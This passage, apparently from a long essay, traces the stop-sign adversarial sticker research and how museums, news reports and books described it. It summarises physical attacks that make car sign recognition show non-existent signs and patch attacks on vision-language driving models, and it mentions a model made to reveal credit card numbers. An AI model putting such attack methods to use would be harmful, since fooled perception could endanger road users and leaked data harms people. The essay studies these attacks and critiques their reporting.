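Two members of that team then helped to test the kind of attack that a car's memory of signs helps. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that look like logos or street art but that a detector classifies as traffic signs. They drove two production cars past the pictures, ten times for each arrangement, and moved the cars away between runs to clear their memory. In 97% of runs the dashboard or central screen showed a 5 km/h limit or a "Children Crossing" sign that did not exist.

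This rate is much higher than any hiding attack has achieved across several cars, and the attacker doesn't have to touch a real sign. That only partly weakens the objection that sabotage is easier, because anyone could also put up an ordinary fake sign. The advantage over a fake sign again depends on people not noticing. In a survey of 121 people, 21% took the pictures for the real sign, but only 41% thought them likely to appear in daily life. Ma and colleagues recorded what the real cars displayed, not whether they braked. In a simulator, a car stopped for a false stop sign in all ten trials.

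### Driving systems that use language models

Some newer experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, which interprets camera images and can explain its decisions in words. Researchers have begun to test these with printed patches too. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) compares several open-source systems in the driving simulator CARLA, where misreading a scene can lead to a wrong manoeuvre. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines whether a patch designed against one model works on another, which also decided the outcome of most of the car tests.

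Researchers also still use RP2 itself to test defences. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a test in which two printed bars were stuck on a real Speed Limit 35 sign and photographed from four distances. Four ordinary classifiers labelled the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and versions trained with the paper's defence did so in 12. The camera was never more than 4.6 metres from the sign, and the bars were not designed to fool the defended models, so an attacker with access to those models might do better.

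## The sign in the Science Museum, in lectures and in books

Two years after the first news reports, the Science Museum in London put a stop sign from the project on show. The museum had asked for the sign, according to *In London?*, a notice from the University of Washington's Security and Privacy Lab, to which Evtimov and Fernandes had belonged. The free exhibition, "Driverless: Who is in Control?", opened on 12 June 2019. In its announcement, published in FE News as *The Science Museum explores a future driven by autonomous vehicles* (2019), the museum said it would explore how much of the technology already existed and how much control people were willing to hand over.

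The exhibition had three sections, on air, land and water. Campbell, the curator, wrote in *Autonomous vehicles*, her blog post for the opening day, that people still react better than AI to unpredictable places such as city streets. Her oldest exhibit was a Citroën DS19 that Britain's Road Research Laboratory had modified in 1960 to steer itself along an electric cable. The laboratory predicted at the time that most British cars would drive themselves by 2010.

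The museum planned to close the exhibition in October 2020. Khan's review, *Self Driving Cars And Boaty McBoatface*, last updated in July 2020, gives a closing date of 5 January 2021. The listings site ArtRabbit gives the same closing date and a start date of 19 August 2020, presumably when the exhibition reopened after the museum's pandemic closure.

The stop sign was probably a minor attraction. Grossman (2019), in *Matrices of numbers*, called the exhibition modest by the museum's standards and found hardly any of the vehicles ready for real use. She and Khan both wrote about a stained-glass car and a set of moral dilemmas about whom a driverless car should spare, but neither mentioned the sign. Campbell, however, chose it as one of five exhibits to discuss in Dezeen's *Science Museum curator picks five designs for a driverless future*.

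According to Tech Policy Lab's *In London?* (2019), visitors could read the question "can self-driving cars see the world as well as you can?" beside the sign.

Campbell told Dezeen that vandalism on a stop sign doesn't change its meaning for a human driver but makes it "unrecognisable to a driverless car" that relies on cameras and AI. The team had never shown its signs to a driverless car. Fernandes, by then a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, was more careful in Tech Policy Lab's announcement, and his account fits the evidence better. He said the aim was to find security problems in self-driving systems to make them safer, and that there "could be weaknesses" in how such cars recognise objects. The lab itself wrote both that the team had made the sign "to fool driverless cars" and, a few lines later, that it had fooled "a machine learning system".

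After discussing the sign, Campbell also raised the worry that AI might one day make moral decisions. The connection is weak, because a model that misreads a stop sign has made an error of perception, and nobody disputes the right answer.

### Which sign the museum showed

The museum probably showed a different sign from the one in the news, which had black and white rectangles on it. The best evidence is UW-Madison's *Teaching machine learning to check senses may avoid sophisticated attacks* (2020), a press release about a research grant, which describes the museum's sign as having "just two narrow bands of disorganized-looking blobs of color". That matches the two horizontal bars that Eykholt and colleagues later made for their attack on object detectors.

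The museum's catalogue is consistent with this. The Science Museum Group's entry, *US Stop Sign with adversarial examples*, describes an aluminium and cardboard sign, 762 mm (30 inches) across, made in 2018. The team had tested the rectangles in 2017 and published its full account of the detector attack in 2018. Campbell's word "unrecognisable" also fits the later stickers better, because they hid the sign from the detector instead of changing its label.

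The credit line suggests that the sign comes from the 2017 preprint, because it names only the four universities behind that paper, while the detector paper also lists Stanford University and Samsung Research America. But Tech Policy Lab included Stanford and Samsung when it announced the exhibit, so the museum may have shortened the list. The date doesn't settle the question either, because the catalogue dates the whole experiment to 2017–18 and "2018" could be approximate. Neither the credit line nor the date outweighs a direct description of the colours. Readers can check this against the photograph that Dezeen published with Campbell's comments.

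A second entry, the Science Museum Group's *Adversarial Stickers*, covers eight loose pieces of printed paper made by "Earlence Fernandes and colleagues". They could belong to either attack, or to a third that the team had only begun to test in 2018, in which stickers made a detector find stop signs where there were none.

If the museum's sign had the coloured bands, some of the best-known accounts have confused two signs. Temple-Raston (2019), reporting for the American broadcaster NPR, described the experiment that produced "Speed Limit 45" and then told listeners that the same sign was hanging in London.

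### Whether the museum owns it

Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and Hyrum Anderson made a stronger claim in their book *Not with a Bug, But with a Sticker* (2023). In its third chapter, *Subtle, Specific, and Ever-Present*, they write that "the very stop sign" from the tests at Magnuson Park, in Seattle, eventually became part of the museum's permanent collection. They also mean the sign that a model mistook for a speed limit sign, so they may have the wrong sign. The catalogue numbers give some evidence about whether the museum owns the sign it did show.

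Hurley explains in *Numbering Objects*, a post on the museum's blog, that staff give an object a temporary number when it arrives and a permanent one once the museum has formally acquired it. The permanent number starts with the year, so object 1998-15 was the fifteenth that the museum acquired in 1998.

The stop sign has the number L2019-494, and the loose stickers have L2019-495. Neither number follows Hurley's pattern, but both resemble L2015-3668, the number of a gold watch. The credit line in Science Museum Group's *Watch* reads "Lent by the Worshipful Company of Clockmakers", so the L probably stands for loan.

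Other exhibits from "Driverless" did join the collection and have ordinary collection numbers. Duckietown (2023), a project that teaches robotics with miniature taxis for rubber ducks, announced that the museum had acquired three of its items in August 2023. The robot taxi is numbered 2023-216. If the museum had acquired the stop sign in the same way, the sign would probably have a similar number.

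Some details fit ownership better than a loan. The sign's credit line names the universities without the words "Lent by". Science Museum Group's *Duckiebot autonomous robot, from Duckietown Project, 2018-2019* credits ETH Zurich and the project in a similar way, and the museum owns that object. Science Museum Group's *About the online collection* also describes the website as a place to find material from the museum's own collections, but the borrowed watch is on the website too, so a catalogue entry doesn't prove ownership. The term "accession number" normally implies ownership, but a public export of Science Museum Group data applies it to the L number of another watch on loan from the Clockmakers, so the term doesn't prove ownership either.

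The numbers make a loan more likely, but Siva Kumar and Anderson may have known of a later transfer that the catalogue does not show.

### Dawn Song's talks and the NPR report

Song, the senior Berkeley author, showed audiences the altered signs within months of the preprint. In her slides for QCon (2017), a software conference in San Francisco, she used them to support the claim that deep learning systems "are easily fooled". She labelled the main results as a stationary lab test, gave Speed Limit 45 as the target and cited all eight authors. National Academies' *Plenary Session* (2019) summarises a plenary lecture on trustworthy machine learning that she gave at a workshop on such attacks in Berkeley in December 2018.

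Song's best-reported talk was at EmTech Digital, a business technology conference in San Francisco, in March 2019. According to MIT Technology Review's *How malevolent machine learning could derail AI* (2019), she argued that adversarial methods could be used against almost any system built on machine learning, and the stop sign was one of her examples. The magazine reported that the stickers fooled "the computer vision systems used in many vehicles" and that her video showed how a car could be tricked. No vehicle used the team's classifier, but the quoted words may be the reporter's and not Song's.

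Another of her examples came from a project with Google, in which her group had shown that a model trained on a company's emails could be made to reveal credit card numbers. Google used the findings to protect Smart Compose, the Gmail tool that suggests text as people type.

Temple-Raston's NPR report, broadcast on 18 September 2019, overstated the car's role the most. She said that the team had fooled a system "while it was driving a car", and that two stickers were enough "to make a self-driving car run a stop sign". The car had only carried the phone, and the black and white design had four stickers. In the same interview, Song described the video more exactly, as showing "the prediction given by the image classification system".

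Temple-Raston did tell listeners about one important limit, that the researchers knew exactly how the classifier worked and which parts of the sign to change. She also said that people developing driverless cars had "tapped the brakes" because of the result, but gave no example. The sign had never fooled driverless cars, but at the end she joked that it "isn't fooling driverless cars anymore" now that it was in a museum.

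### DARPA and the grant that Prakash joined

Temple-Raston used the stop sign to explain why the US military was paying for research on fooling AI. She said the sign had caught DARPA's attention, and interviewed Hava Siegelmann, who ran the agency's GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) programme. Siegelmann worried that a coloured sticker on a tank could make a model mistake it for an ambulance, so that guards would open the gates. She had told MIT Technology Review that GARD was looking for models that could withstand many kinds of attack, not just particular ones.

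This gives some support to the statement in Prakash's Michigan profile that the sticker work inspired GARD, but does not confirm it, because Siegelmann did not tell NPR that the programme began with the stop sign.

Prakash later worked on defences under a $2.7 million DARPA grant, which UW-Madison announced in May 2020. Somesh Jha, a Wisconsin computer scientist, led the team, with Prakash, Kassem Fawaz and Nicolas Papernot as co-investigators. One of their ideas was to have a machine check its sensors against each other, much as Tarek El-Gaaly of the start-up Voyage had suggested in 2017. Jha said lidar could show that a supposed speed limit sign was an octagon, the wrong shape for that sign.

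Jha said the difficulty is making a system robust without making it useless. An algorithm that calls every object a cat would be hard to attack, but nobody would want it.

Jha said that an attack of this kind on a vehicle in the real world "could be really catastrophic", but also that such attacks were "largely theoretical now". Both statements are reasonable, but few popular accounts include the second. The press release is less reliable on the experiment. According to the press release, the stickers made computers see "an umbrella, bottle or banana", but it also quotes Jha as saying that object detectors identified the sign as a speed limit sign. The speed limit result came from the 2017 classifier. None of the 80 labels used by the detector, YOLO v2, was for a speed limit sign.

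### Books and reading lists

Siva Kumar and Anderson treat the stickers as a symbol of a whole field and put the sticker in the title of their book. They write that only one other attack has captured the attention of people who work on AI to a similar degree, the altered photograph of a panda that a classifier labels a gibbon. They are probably right about the stop-sign attack's fame. But although both are specialists in AI security, they describe it as one that "fooled AI systems in autonomous vehicles", the same mistake that newspapers made in 2017.

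eCampusOntario's *Adversarial Example in Physical World*, a section of Bestan Maaroof's open Canadian textbook *Winning the Battle for Secure ML* (2025), is more accurate than most popular accounts. It introduces the experiment as a white-box attack by researchers on "their own trained road sign recognition models", which covers the two limits that those accounts leave out. Maaroof adapted the passage from a research survey and the stop-sign paper, which probably explains why it is better than versions based on the news.

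The textbook uses the sign more narrowly than Song's talks or NPR did. Maaroof presents it as evidence that printed changes to a real object can fool a model, alongside a sticker that makes a classifier label a banana as a toaster and a 3D-printed turtle that a network classifies as a rifle. He leaves out the hand-cropping and the later tests on object detectors and cars. According to a video caption, the classifier gets the sign right "too late for the car to reliably stop", which could lead students to think the classifier was controlling the car. The passage also attributes the posters to "C&W attacks and other algorithms", but the team used RP2. C&W is an older method for altering digital images.

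In *Three Paper Thursday*, a guest post on a blog by security researchers at the University of Cambridge, Shepherd calls the work perhaps the best-known paper on physical attacks. He discusses it alongside the Illinois group's finding that standard detectors still picked up the altered signs, and concludes that claims of an imminent threat need "more credible evidence". His reading of the two papers is sound, but his list leaves out the team's later reply, which used new stickers.

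Shepherd also questions the experiment's credibility because the team altered both training datasets and, he says, did not explain the specific changes. This criticism is too harsh, at least for the American dataset, because the researchers had explained how they chose which signs to keep.

### Whose stop sign it is

Temple-Raston called the sign "Dawn Song's special stop sign" and said that Song had led the team. The Wisconsin press release called the exhibit in London "one of Prakash's stop signs". The Washington security lab called it "the UW Stop Sign". Innovators Under 35's *Bo Li* (2020), a profile for an award to young researchers, credited the black and white stickers to "Bo Li and her colleagues" and wrongly said that the team designed them for an approaching autonomous vehicle. The museum credits the sign to four universities and the loose stickers only to Fernandes.

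Most of these choices are easy to explain. NPR had interviewed Song, the award was for Li, and Prakash was a co-investigator on the grant that Wisconsin was announcing. Wisconsin could have claimed a closer connection, since Fernandes had joined its faculty, but the release does not mention him.

The published paper doesn't support crediting the sign to any one researcher. Eykholt and Evtimov are joint first authors, which in computer science usually means that they did most of the work, yet none of these accounts credits either of them with the sign. Prakash, Kohno and Song are listed last, where senior researchers usually appear. That order fits a project with several supervisors better than one that Song or Prakash led alone, so the museum's credit to the four universities is the fairest of these accounts.
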